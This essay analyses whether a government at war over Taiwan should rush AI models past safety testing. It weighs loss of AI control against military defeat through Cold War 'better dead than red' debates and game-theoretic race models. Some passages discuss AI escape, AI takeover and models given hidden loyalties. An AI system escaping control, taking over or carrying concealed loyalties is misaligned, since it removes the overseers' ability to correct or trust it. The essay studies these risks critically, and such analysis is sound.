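In late 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the announcement on November 30. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, as saying the time would go mainly to better alignment and to protecting the model's weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

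The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the delay matters much less than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although the group suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is low because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and when pretraining begins, the company can presumably use what its researchers have learned.

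Lifland means this as a criticism, because the group wants AI development to slow down much more. But the estimate also suggests that a company that refused to spend six weeks on safety before a training run would gain only a few days of progress, which seems too little to justify the added risk.

Delays that slow the research itself set progress back further. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next one. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and estimated that repeated 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by about four months. A government that hoped to win a long technological contest might therefore have better reason to object to such waits than to one late training run.

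The estimate of two to three days is less relevant to a country already at war. It concerns when AI will reach certain levels of ability, while a general wants a particular model by a particular date. If training starts six weeks late, the model may still arrive about six weeks late, even if it is better. The estimate also assumes that research continues, but war could draw away staff or cut off supplies of the advanced chips made in Taiwan. Finally, Anthropic's delay came before training, whereas the government in the Taiwan example wants to cut safety work on a finished model.

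### Where haste plausibly helps

Haste probably helps most with models that developers have already tested and released. A staff officer could use one to compare supply routes, and a network defender could use one to find and repair software flaws before the enemy exploited them. People can check much of this work before acting on it, and the main obstacles are often approvals and access to data. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) lists resilience to cyberattacks among the areas where the US military should look for ways to use AI. A network defender would still need to limit what the model could change, since a bad repair could shut down the network.

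Rushing a finished but unreleased model into use has a real but uncertain benefit, and a government may be able to get much of that benefit without giving the model wide access. Analysts could consult the model on computers cut off from other networks while testers continued their work. The testers could start with the faults most likely to rule the model out. The government would give up the speed of letting the model act on its own, which is the use in which a hidden fault could do the most damage.

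Rushing to train a stronger model makes the least sense. Suppose training takes three months and the safety work that follows takes either two weeks or three months. The model would be ready after either three and a half months or six. Shortening the safety work would gain nothing if the war was decided before the earlier date, and in a war that lasted for years, the extra two and a half months of use might not matter much. It would matter most if the war was decided between the two dates or soon afterward, but a government could not know whether that would happen when it started training.

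## Whether defeat could be as bad as losing control of AI

A government can justify a large risk of losing control of its AI only if K, the number of times worse that catastrophe would be than defeat, is small. Nobody can measure K, but for much of the Cold War people debated a very similar question, whether a nuclear war that might kill everyone would be worse than Soviet rule.

A person's K can be inferred from the largest risk of catastrophe they would accept to turn certain defeat into certain victory. For someone with a K of 10, that risk is 10%. Someone with a K below 1 would choose catastrophe over defeat.

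### Better dead than red

In the late 1950s, American anti-communists popularized the slogan "better dead than red", and supporters of nuclear disarmament reversed it to "better red than dead". The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote in 1958 that if the only alternatives were Communist domination and human extinction, domination would be the lesser evil.

Taken literally, the anti-communist slogan puts K below 1. The writer Irving Kristol came close to defending that position. *The Quick and the Dead*, a May 1958 editorial in Worldview, quotes him asking "whether it is ever possible that no world should be preferable to some worlds". The editors answered that it never is. In their view, a man may choose his own death for the sake of other people's lives, but he may not take part in the suicide of the human race. They added that in 500 or 1,000 years it would not seem very important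 which side had won.

A very low K also implies something few people would accept. If K is 0.5, a certain catastrophe is exactly as bad as a 50% chance of defeat. A government with an even chance of winning would then have no reason to prefer fighting on to a certain catastrophe.

Russell (1961) made the case for a high K in *Has Man a Future?* When the American revolutionary Patrick Henry asked for liberty or death, his death might have helped other people become free, but a nuclear war could not do that. It might kill everyone, and Russell thought that even the luckiest survivors would live under harsh governments that rationed all the necessities of life. But if Communism won, later generations could improve it, however bad it was at first. Russell wrote that the dreadful tyrannies of the past "have been reformed or swept away".

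Events since then mostly support him. Communist governments across Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up two years later. However, many people died before these governments fell, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, so recovery can take longer than a lifetime.

The American philosopher Sidney Hook (1962) took the other side in a magazine symposium on the Cold War. He thought the West was defending people's freedom to choose their own way of life and to say no to tyranny. Hook asked why the West had expected anyone to die fighting Hitler if the fear of a nuclear holocaust justified surrender. The American Spectator's *Sidney Hook* (1984) recalls the line that it is better to be a live jackal than a dead lion, but only "for jackals, not men". Hook's argument is a good reply to someone who thinks survival matters most. It works less well against Russell,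 because the people who died fighting Hitler left others alive to enjoy the freedom they had won.

The two men also disagreed about the facts. Hook called it "the sheerest dogmatism" to predict that a nuclear war would destroy all life. His willingness to run the risk doesn't show that he had a low K, because he may have thought the risk was small. A general who wants to cut safety work on an AI model may likewise think that losing control would be far worse than defeat but very unlikely.

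Hook also thought it "patently absurd" that the West had to choose between nuclear war and surrender. Irving Howe, a critic who took part in the same symposium, *The Cold War and the West* (1962), rejected both "better red than dead" and "better dead than red" while other courses of action remained. *Civil Defense* answers the diplomat George Kennan, who had said it was better to be red than dead, by pointing out that the United States had so far avoided being either. A government with a half-tested AI model also usually has options besides risking loss of control or accepting defeat, such as letting analysts consult the model on isolated computers.

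In *The Future of Mankind* (1958), the German philosopher Karl Jaspers gave roughly equal weight to the danger that the bomb could end life and the danger that totalitarian rule could end any life worth living. According to *Nuclear existentialism* (Bousquet, 2024), Jaspers regarded a commitment to sacrifice as "the foundation of true humanity" and thought people were most faithful to their nature when they reached beyond mere life. Weighting the two dangers equally would make K equal to 1. But Jaspers was mainly trying to change how people thought and lived, so it would be a mistake to treat the equal weighting as his considered estimate.

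### Schell on extinction

In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the American journalist Jonathan Schell argued that extinction, which he called "the second death", differs in kind from other losses. After a war, survivors can mourn the dead and carry on with what they cared about, but extinction leaves no survivors and prevents future generations from being born. Schell thought it made no sense to destroy humanity for any human purpose, because every such purpose would disappear with it. He concluded that people have no right to gamble with extinction, even when they are unsure how likely it is, because nobody would get another chance.

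Taken literally, this makes K infinite and rules out taking any risk. A reader could instead accept Schell's account of what makes extinction different but conclude only that K is very large.

Schell's argument also applies less directly to losing control of AI than to a war that kills everyone. An AI system that overpowered every government might leave most people alive but permanently powerless. Depending on how it treated them, that could be closer to a foreign dictatorship than to extinction, which would lower K.

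### The warning about AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might apply "better dead than red" to AI. They are especially worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over all the work of designing the next generation of AI. They think a government that pursued this at full speed would probably lose control, even with the best safeguards available in 2025. But governments might try it anyway, because success could give one country complete dominance over the rest.

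If "probably" means a chance of at least 50%, the gamble makes sense only when K is 2 or less, even if success would turn certain defeat into certain victory. Officials would have to believe that losing to a rival was at least half as bad as losing control of AI. Hendrycks and his coauthors predict this reasoning but don't endorse it, and they compare several powers taking such gambles to "global Russian roulette". Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, later said it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

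The same paper also contains the start of a good argument for a low K. Hendrycks and colleagues think the only country with superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. It might find every enemy submarine and missile launcher, leaving its rivals unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. AI surveillance might then support an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

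### A dictatorship that never ends

Russell's argument works only if tyranny eventually ends. Lock-in is a political order, such as a world dictatorship, that nobody could later undo. If defeat led to lock-in, people could never recover from it, which is also what makes extinction so bad.

Hook had already made a version of this argument. He wrote that resistance to Hitler had relied on the existence of countries that were still free or hostile to him. A Communist government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could order a community to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed. The Soviet Union never had that monopoly, so its collapse doesn't show that Hook was wrong.

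The economist Bryan Caplan developed the idea in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argued that totalitarian governments have often softened when an old leader died and a less committed one took over, as happened after Stalin and Mao. The example of richer and freer countries also weakened them. Under a world government, there would be no such countries, and new technology might help the rulers live longer or choose loyal successors. Caplan guessed that a totalitarian world government had a 5% chance of emerging in the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He suggested that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

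AI could remove another way dictatorships end. In October 1989, East German security forces in Leipzig let a huge protest go ahead when they might have fired on it. A dictator whose police and soldiers were obedient machines would not have to worry that they would hold back. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing to build superintelligence, but they think it is reasonable to fear that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent.

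Many researchers therefore group lock-in with extinction. Nick Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as one that either ends intelligent life from Earth prematurely or permanently and drastically destroys its potential for desirable development. A permanent world dictatorship could meet that definition even if billions of people remained alive. But some existential catastrophes can be worse than others. Many lives under a dictatorship are still worth living, and some dictatorships are much crueler than others. Someone who is certain that defeat would lead to permanent dictatorship, and thinks that would be as bad as losing control of AI, has a K of 1.

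### Human takeover and AI takeover

Tom Davidson (2025) argues in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* that a world seized by a person using AI might be worse than one seized by the AI itself. A person who takes over the world is likely to be unusually ruthless, and may be vengeful or sadistic. Current AI models tend to behave fairly well because of their training data, whereas evolution and society have often rewarded people for being selfish. An AI ruler might also be more competent, though a human ruler could get much of that benefit from AI advice.

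Davidson recognizes that an AI takeover would be evidence that alignment had failed, so the AI might have alien values. He also expects future models to spend more of their training on carrying out tasks in automated environments, which could make them less decent than current ones. These concerns matter a great deal in the Taiwan example, because a model that a government had trained to fight and released before its developers finished the safety work would be among the least likely to rule kindly.

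The human side of the comparison doesn't fit a war over Taiwan very well either, because Davidson is asking about a person who has taken over the world. A government that wins control of an island has done far less than that, and its leaders may be no crueler than before. His argument could support a K below 1 if defeat led to a sadist ruling the world, but very few defeats would lead to that.

### Why the winner might not dominate

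The argument for a low K holds only if victory brings a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom describes as enough of a lead "to achieve complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt that whoever builds the most capable AI first would get such an advantage.

AI may improve in many small steps, each of which might be useful without being enough to defeat a country one generation behind. A country might need to be 15 generations ahead to win. Such a lead would be hard to build because rivals can usually copy an advance more cheaply than the leader can make it. They can also train their own models on the leader's outputs or steal its weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a cybersecurity scale on which only the fifth and highest level can stop the best-resourced state hackers, and they put AI companies at about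 level two or three.

Better AI may turn into military power only slowly, since armies still need factories to build large numbers of weapons. A rival that feared domination could sabotage the leader's data centers or attack them with missiles. It might still have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon's view that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that could protect a nuclear arsenal.

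Rapid self-improvement could produce a much larger lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also make losing control more likely, and a country cannot dominate the world with an AI system it doesn't control. They admit that none of these points is conclusive. For example, AI might improve security enough to prevent theft, or a leader might pull ahead before its rivals reacted.

They note that losing a race to build AI is much less frightening if AI doesn't bring this kind of advantage, because the loser can still defend itself and catch up. They also suggest that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance, which would put K above 1 even after the worst kind of defeat.

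K depends heavily on the chance that defeat leads to lock-in. Suppose that an ordinary defeat does 1 unit of harm, permanent dictatorship 500 and losing control of AI 1,000 (these numbers are invented). The table shows the break-even risk when an unfinished model would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 60%, assuming for now that victory carries no danger of dictatorship.

| Chance that defeat leads to permanent dictatorship | K | Break-even risk |
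|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 167 | 0.06% |
| 10% | 20 | 0.5% |
| 100% | 2 | 6.3% |

Even a 1% chance of lock-in makes up most of the expected harm of defeat, so it is reasonable for a general to worry about it. But a 10% chance of lock-in justifies only about half a percentage point of added catastrophe risk. To justify a double-digit risk, K would have to be about 1.4 or less. Permanent dictatorship would then have to be at least about 70% as bad as losing control, even if defeat were certain to lead to lock-in, and worse still if it were not certain.

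### Dictatorship after a victory

Victory could lead to dictatorship too. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. A president with the world's most capable AI might not need the cooperation of Congress, the courts or even the army.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson puts the chance of someone using AI to seize political power at about 10% over the next 30 years. He describes three ways it could happen. AI systems throughout a government might be loyal to one person, makers of AI systems might hide loyalties in them, or a small group might have exclusive access to the most capable AI.

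War makes all three easier. Soldiers expect to obey a single chain of command, and secrecy limits who can use or inspect a model. Cutting safety work could make hidden loyalties in particular more dangerous, because the testers who look for unintended behavior are also the most likely to discover that someone has tampered with a model.

Defeat affects K only to the extent that it is worse than victory. In the table, a 1% chance of lock-in after defeat gives a K of 167. If victory carried a 0.5% chance of an equally bad dictatorship at home, K would rise to about 290. If the two chances were equal, K would return to about 1,000.

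An American might reasonably think that a Chinese victory would be more likely than an American one to lead to permanent dictatorship, since China is already a one-party state. But that fact doesn't establish how much more likely it would be.

### What Taiwan would lose

Limited wars rarely destroy the countries that lose them. Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that conquest eliminated many states between 1816 and 1945 but very few since. Taiwan would be the exception in a war over the island, because defeat would end its self-rule.

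If China defeated Taiwan, the island's 23 million people would lose their democracy and probably many of their personal freedoms. In 2022 the Chinese government published a policy paper that dropped an earlier promise not to station troops or administrators on the island after unification. China had also promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy, but since 2020 the authorities there have used a national security law to imprison opposition politicians and close newspapers.

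For Taiwan, then, a fairly low K is defensible. If losing control of AI would kill everyone there, a K of 10 would mean that defeat was as bad as about 2.3 million deaths. Some Taiwanese would say defeat is that bad, and many might risk their lives to prevent it.

However, Taiwan's history also supports Russell's point about recovery. The island was under martial law from 1949 to 1987 and held its first direct presidential election in 1996. A government in Beijing that regarded democracy on Taiwan as a threat would be much harder to reform from within, but change would remain possible as long as people still lived on the island.

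The Taiwanese probably would not decide how much safety work to skip, since the frontier model belongs to the United States or China. An American government might adopt Taiwan's K out of sympathy, but it would then be imposing a risk on Americans that was justified by what the Taiwanese stood to lose.

### What the United States would lose

If Taiwan fell, the United States would lose a partner and much of its influence in the western Pacific, but Americans would not come under Chinese rule. Japan and South Korea might stop relying on American protection and build nuclear weapons, or accept a larger role for China in the region. These would be serious losses, but defeat in Vietnam, where some 58,000 American troops died, did not threaten the U.S. government.

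Much of the harm would also occur whoever won. In most of the CSIS wargames, the United States and its allies stopped the invasion but still lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Losses that victory would not prevent, such as dead sailors and wrecked chip factories, don't count toward the difference between defeat and victory.

Suppose that losing control of AI would kill all 340 million Americans. If K is 10, defeat over Taiwan would be as bad for the United States as 34 million American deaths. Even if K is 100, defeat would be as bad as 3.4 million deaths, about eight times the number of Americans who died in the Second World War. If losing control would kill only one American in ten, a K of 10 would also mean that defeat is as bad as 3.4 million deaths.

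The best argument for a lower K is that if China captured Taiwan's chip factories and the United States lost its supply, China might take a lead in AI and eventually use it to dominate everyone. But the factories depend on machines, materials and engineers from several countries, and might not survive the war in working order. China would then have to turn its lead in chips into a lead in AI, use that to dominate everyone, and make its domination permanent. Unless someone can show that this chain of events is likely, a K in the hundreds or higher seems more plausible for the United States than a K of 10.

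### What China's leaders would lose

For China as a country, defeat would mean failing to take Taiwan, which it doesn't govern now. It would lose ships, soldiers and prestige, and Taiwan might declare formal independence. Most of China's 1.4 billion people would still live where they do now, so K should again be high.

Xi Jinping and other senior officials could have much more at stake. Xi has promised unification as part of national rejuvenation, and a failed invasion might cost him his position. Argentina's military government fell within about a year and a half of losing the Falklands War in 1982. But Saddam Hussein stayed in power after his army's rout in 1991. Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that highly repressive rulers can often survive a modest defeat, while rulers of partly repressive states are more likely to face exile, prison or death even after a small one.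 China's leaders are probably closer to the first group, so they might have less to fear from ending a losing war than outsiders assume.

A leader who expects to die after a defeat might have a personal K close to 1, because he would lose his life either way and only his concern for his family and country would make a catastrophe worse than defeat. Russell was sure that Hitler, facing defeat, would have preferred the end of the human race to surrender. An American president would more likely lose an election, and so has less personal reason to gamble.

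The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a war over Taiwan might become nuclear. The side that is losing has the stronger reason to use these weapons. If China's leaders thought an American victory would end their rule, they might threaten or carry out a nuclear attack to prevent it. The danger would then come from winning rather than losing, which makes victory less valuable to the United States and raises K.

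## Whether a rival's risk-taking justifies one's own

A government may agree that losing control of AI would be far worse than defeat and still see no point in restraint. It may reason that if the enemy is going to release a dangerous system anyway, holding back only makes the enemy's system more likely to come first. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay that disputes this reasoning, quotes a defender of racing: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

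The argument is most persuasive when it is about safety as well as victory. Suppose China's model carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it is deployed first, and the American model would carry none if its developers finished the safety work. If each side has an even chance of being first, the total risk is 7.5%, all of it from the Chinese model. If haste raises the American chance to 60%, the Chinese model's contribution falls to 6%, because it comes first only 40% of the time. Haste therefore lowers the total risk only if the rushed American model adds less than 1.5 percentage points. Since that model comes first 60% of the time, its own risk must be below 2.5%.

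In general, let R be the risk of the rival's system, q the chance of being first with the safety work done, and g the increase in that chance from haste. Haste lowers the total risk when the hurried system's own risk is below

gR / (q + g)

The limit is higher if victory counts too. If coming first also wins the war and K is 10, the hurried American model could carry a risk of up to 3.9%. Because it doesn't always come first, its overall chance of causing a catastrophe would be up to 2.4%. That limit would be about 1% if China's model were perfectly safe, so a reckless enemy can more than double the risk worth taking.

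### What the argument assumes

The calculation assumes that the risk from China's model stays at 15%. But Chinese officials might learn that the Americans had cut their testing and cut their own in response. If that raised the risk from China's model to 18.75%, the model would again contribute 7.5% to the total risk despite being less likely to come first, and cutting American testing could no longer lower the total. If China's response also restored the even odds, the United States would have accepted more danger without improving its chance of coming first.

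Officials in Beijing can make the same argument with the countries reversed. If each government puts the other's accident risk at 15% and its own at 2%, both will hurry, even though at least one estimate must be wrong.

The limit is also only as reliable as a government's estimate of its rival's risk. With these odds the limit is a sixth of that risk, so if China's model actually carries a 3% risk, the hurried American model has to carry less than 0.5%. Governments have misjudged even simpler facts about their rivals. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that in 1957 the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in building intercontinental missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had four, compared with its own 40. The paper also quotes Albert Einstein,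 who said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Finally, the calculation includes only the risk from the first system released. Releasing a model first reduces the danger from China's model only if it stops China from releasing that model later. If both countries release their models, the 15% risk from China's model remains and the American model adds its own.

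This last assumption seems the least plausible in a war over Taiwan. China would be unlikely to withhold its model because the Americans had started using theirs, and might well release it sooner. The assumption could hold if the American model ended the war within days, disabled China's data centers or gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage. A government that relies on the argument should be able to say which of these it expects.

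### A lead that buys time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a different reason to get ahead, which is that a country could use part of its lead to work on safety. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he suggests that a country with a two-year lead might slow down for six months at a critical moment, or move a large share of its computing power to alignment research. With a lead of only two months, it would have no time to spare.

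This is a good argument for a lead that comes from better chips or protecting research against theft. In the Taiwan example, a side that was six months ahead could finish its three months of safety work and still be first. But if a side gets its lead by cutting that work from three months to two weeks, it gains about two and a half months, and doing the skipped work later would use them up.

Safety work may be more productive later, when researchers have a more capable system to study and can use AI to help. That is a reason to save some effort for the end, but the saved effort doesn't help if the armed forces have already connected the half-tested model to their networks.

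A large lead might also provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a country facing permanent military inferiority would have reason to strike its rival's data centers before it was too late. That country might hold off if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spend on safety. Aschenbrenner also expects strong incentives for first strikes, and says "all bets are off" if the race ends during a world war.

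*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that Aschenbrenner's account of AI as a national struggle makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. Chinese officials who read that America must win no matter what may reasonably conclude that they need to hurry. This is another way a rival can react, though it doesn't show that Aschenbrenner is wrong about China's intentions.

### Three models of a race

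Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out how each side would respond to the other. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side would want to change its own, given the other's.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest models of a race to build AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

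A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" toward a rival if that rival builds a working AI. At an enmity of 1, losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster. Relative to winning, K is the loss from a disaster divided by the loss from a rival's win. K is therefore 1 divided by enmity, so an enmity of 0.5 means that K is 2.

Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams. When the maximum skill is 1, a team with no skill that takes no precautions can tie with one with maximum skill that takes every precaution. When the maximum is 2, skill matters more.

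| Enmity | Maximum skill | Teams don't know anyone's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone's skill is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

These percentages come from too simple a formula to be taken literally, but the comparisons between them are more useful. The race is safer when enmity is lower and when the technology rewards skill more than cutting corners. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. If the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, and enmity and maximum skill are both 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. The teams are safest when they know the least, because a team that discovers a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions.

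*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time in which two states gradually learn more about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. In this model, more enmity never makes the race safer.

The model also suggests that a state slightly behind can be more dangerous than one that is level. If it badly wants to avoid losing and its current technology has a decent chance of working, it may gamble at once, whereas if it caught up, it could get the same performance with less risk. A state that is hopelessly behind gains too little from gambling to try it. If the state slightly behind gambles, the leader may hurry too, partly to end the race before the other side causes a disaster. In the Taiwan example, the side that is losing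 the war and has the less advanced AI would have the most reason to gamble.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can backfire. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both sides always use their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the side that is behind can hold back, and above 20% the leader can as well. An advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could lead both sides to use a version they had been avoiding. This is less of a worry when enmity is high, because both sides are more likely to be using the dangerous version already. Sharing safety research may therefore make more sense between enemies at war than between mild rivals.

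Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, so the better team doesn't always win. They call a race "decisive" when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because taking a safety risk then improves a team's chance of winning by more.

They find that when states learn how close the race is, they may compete less hard if they are far apart but abandon safety to get ahead if they are close. Public knowledge is worse than secrecy only when the race is very decisive. A war over Taiwan might be that kind of race if both sides' models were nearly ready and a few weeks' lead could settle the outcome. Telling the enemy exactly how close one's own model was to release could then do more harm than good.

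Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. The race becomes more dangerous, since each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. This case is closer to a war in which both sides use their models.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Each side has little reason to trust the other's promise to hold back, because the other would gain by breaking it.

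Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma instead. Each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman start with the usual motive for a race, the assumption that superintelligence would let its owner overpower any other military. They argue that a system this powerful would also threaten its owner if it escaped, and that the rapid improvement behind such a military lead would make escape more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that rapid improvement would increase the risk of escape.

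In an example of the game, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Even quite unreliable inspections could provide that much confidence.

The result depends on the payoffs, which Katzke and Futerman chose for illustration. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 points, a state would need to think its rival was more likely than not to hold back before restraint made sense. Someone who expected to dominate the world safely by racing alone would value that outcome at far more than 2 points.

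They also describe a case in which a self-interested state would race. The United States thinks its superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, but if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will. They assume that Chinese dominance would be as bad for the United States as losing control, so building is the smaller risk. This assumption sets K, the harm of losing control divided by the harm of Chinese dominance, at 1. If China's system were certain to stay under Chinese control, the United States should build its own only if K is below 2. If China's system also had a 10% chance of escaping, the limit would rise only to 2.25.

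*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows how either game can arise from one set of payoffs. The first country to develop the technology gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates by giving less attention to risk, both suffer a shared loss c. If only one accelerates, the careful country has a chance x, less than one half, of coming first.

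Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they can both hold back, and neither gains by accelerating first. If accelerating raises the chance of coming first from 50% to 60%, the gain is a tenth of the difference between winning and losing. If it also adds a 1% chance of catastrophe, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when K is below 10.

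In this model, a country always does better to accelerate once its rival has, because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country with a reckless rival already bears all of c, so joining in adds no danger. Defenders of racing need to show that one's own haste makes no difference once the enemy is being reckless, but the model includes this as an assumption. Two hurried projects seem likely to be more dangerous than one, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies could change if they were.

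### How bad a catastrophe must be to stop a race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing. Two states each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or "pause". A state that pauses takes full precautions, which slows it down, but it can still come first. The choice therefore resembles the one in the Taiwan example, between finishing the safety work and cutting it short.

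A system from a state that paused is safe, while one from a state that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers and warn that it is very uncertain. A safe win is worth 1, and when the winner takes all, a safe loss is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −C to each state. Defeat is therefore 1 worse than winning and a catastrophe is 1 + C worse, so C = K − 1.

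Racing helps a state more when luck matters less. Roussel and colleagues measure this with a number for technological uncertainty. When it is 0.1 and the two states are equally capable, a state that races against one that pauses has this chance of coming first:

1 / (1 + e^(−0.15/0.1)) = 82%

The table shows the average payoff to one state for three values of C.

| What the states do | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
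|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses and the rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both states would be better off if both paused. When C is 4, a state should do whatever it expects its rival to do. When C is 10, it should pause even if its rival races.

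The first change comes when C, the harm from a catastrophe divided by the value of a safe win, is about 1.6. Racing against a rival that pauses raises the chance of a safe win from 50% to 69.5% and the chance of a catastrophe from zero to 12.3%. Dividing the 19.5-point increase in safe wins by the 12.3-point increase in catastrophes gives about 1.6. If C is lower than that, racing is the only stable outcome.

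The second change comes at about 8.9. If the rival is already racing, joining in raises the chance of a safe win from 18.2% to 42.5%. The chance of a catastrophe rises only from 12.3% to 15%, because one dangerous system often replaces another. The gain is about 8.9 times the added risk. Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, each side pauses whatever the other does.

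The states race if K is below about 2.6, need trust to pause if it is between 2.6 and 9.9, and pause regardless if it is higher. The claim that restraint is pointless therefore has merit, since a rival's recklessness can make it rational to take a risk that would be irrational against a careful rival. But this is true only for a limited range of K, and a K in the hundreds, which seems plausible for the United States in a war over Taiwan, is far above that range.

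The exact limits depend heavily on the inputs. If technological uncertainty is 0.2, racing improves a state's chance of coming first by less, and the limits for C fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Inequality between the states also matters. A state far enough ahead to have a 95% chance of coming first when both behave the same way should pause regardless of what its rival does. The weaker state can raise its chance from 5% to 19% by racing, and should do so unless C is above about 3.9. Stafford and colleagues likewise found that a state that is behind can be the more dangerous one.

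The upper limit also depends on the race ending when the first system is released. Suppose instead that both states eventually release their systems, the risks are independent, and the winner benefits from victory only if neither system causes a catastrophe. Joining a rival that is already racing then raises the chance of a catastrophe from 15% to about 28%, and the upper limit for C falls from 8.9 to about 1.6. The rival's risk-taking is therefore a much weaker justification for racing if being first doesn't stop the rival from releasing its system.

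Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make a pause more likely. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the new government safety institutes. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in his 2026 memorandum Hegseth treats moving too slowly as the greater danger. Public concern may be rising without much effect on the people who would make this decision in a war.

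### How war changes the calculation

War makes losing worse, or at least feel worse, which makes racing more attractive in all these models. But enmity in the models means how bad defeat would be compared with a catastrophe, not how much the two sides hate each other. After a month of fighting, Americans may hate the Chinese government far more, even though losing Taiwan is no closer to being as bad as a worldwide disaster. A cabinet that lets anger lower its estimate of K is making a mistake. But K really is lower if the enemy plans to conquer the country or kill its people.

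Trust would be harder to establish, and the amount a government needs depends on K. The table uses the payoffs from Roussel and colleagues with two equal states.

| K | Chance that the rival holds back needed to justify doing the same |
|---|---|
| 3 | 79% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 8 | 7% |

Suppose one side thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will hold back, and war lowers that estimate to 20%. That drop is enough to move the first side from restraint to racing if K is 5, but not if K is 8.

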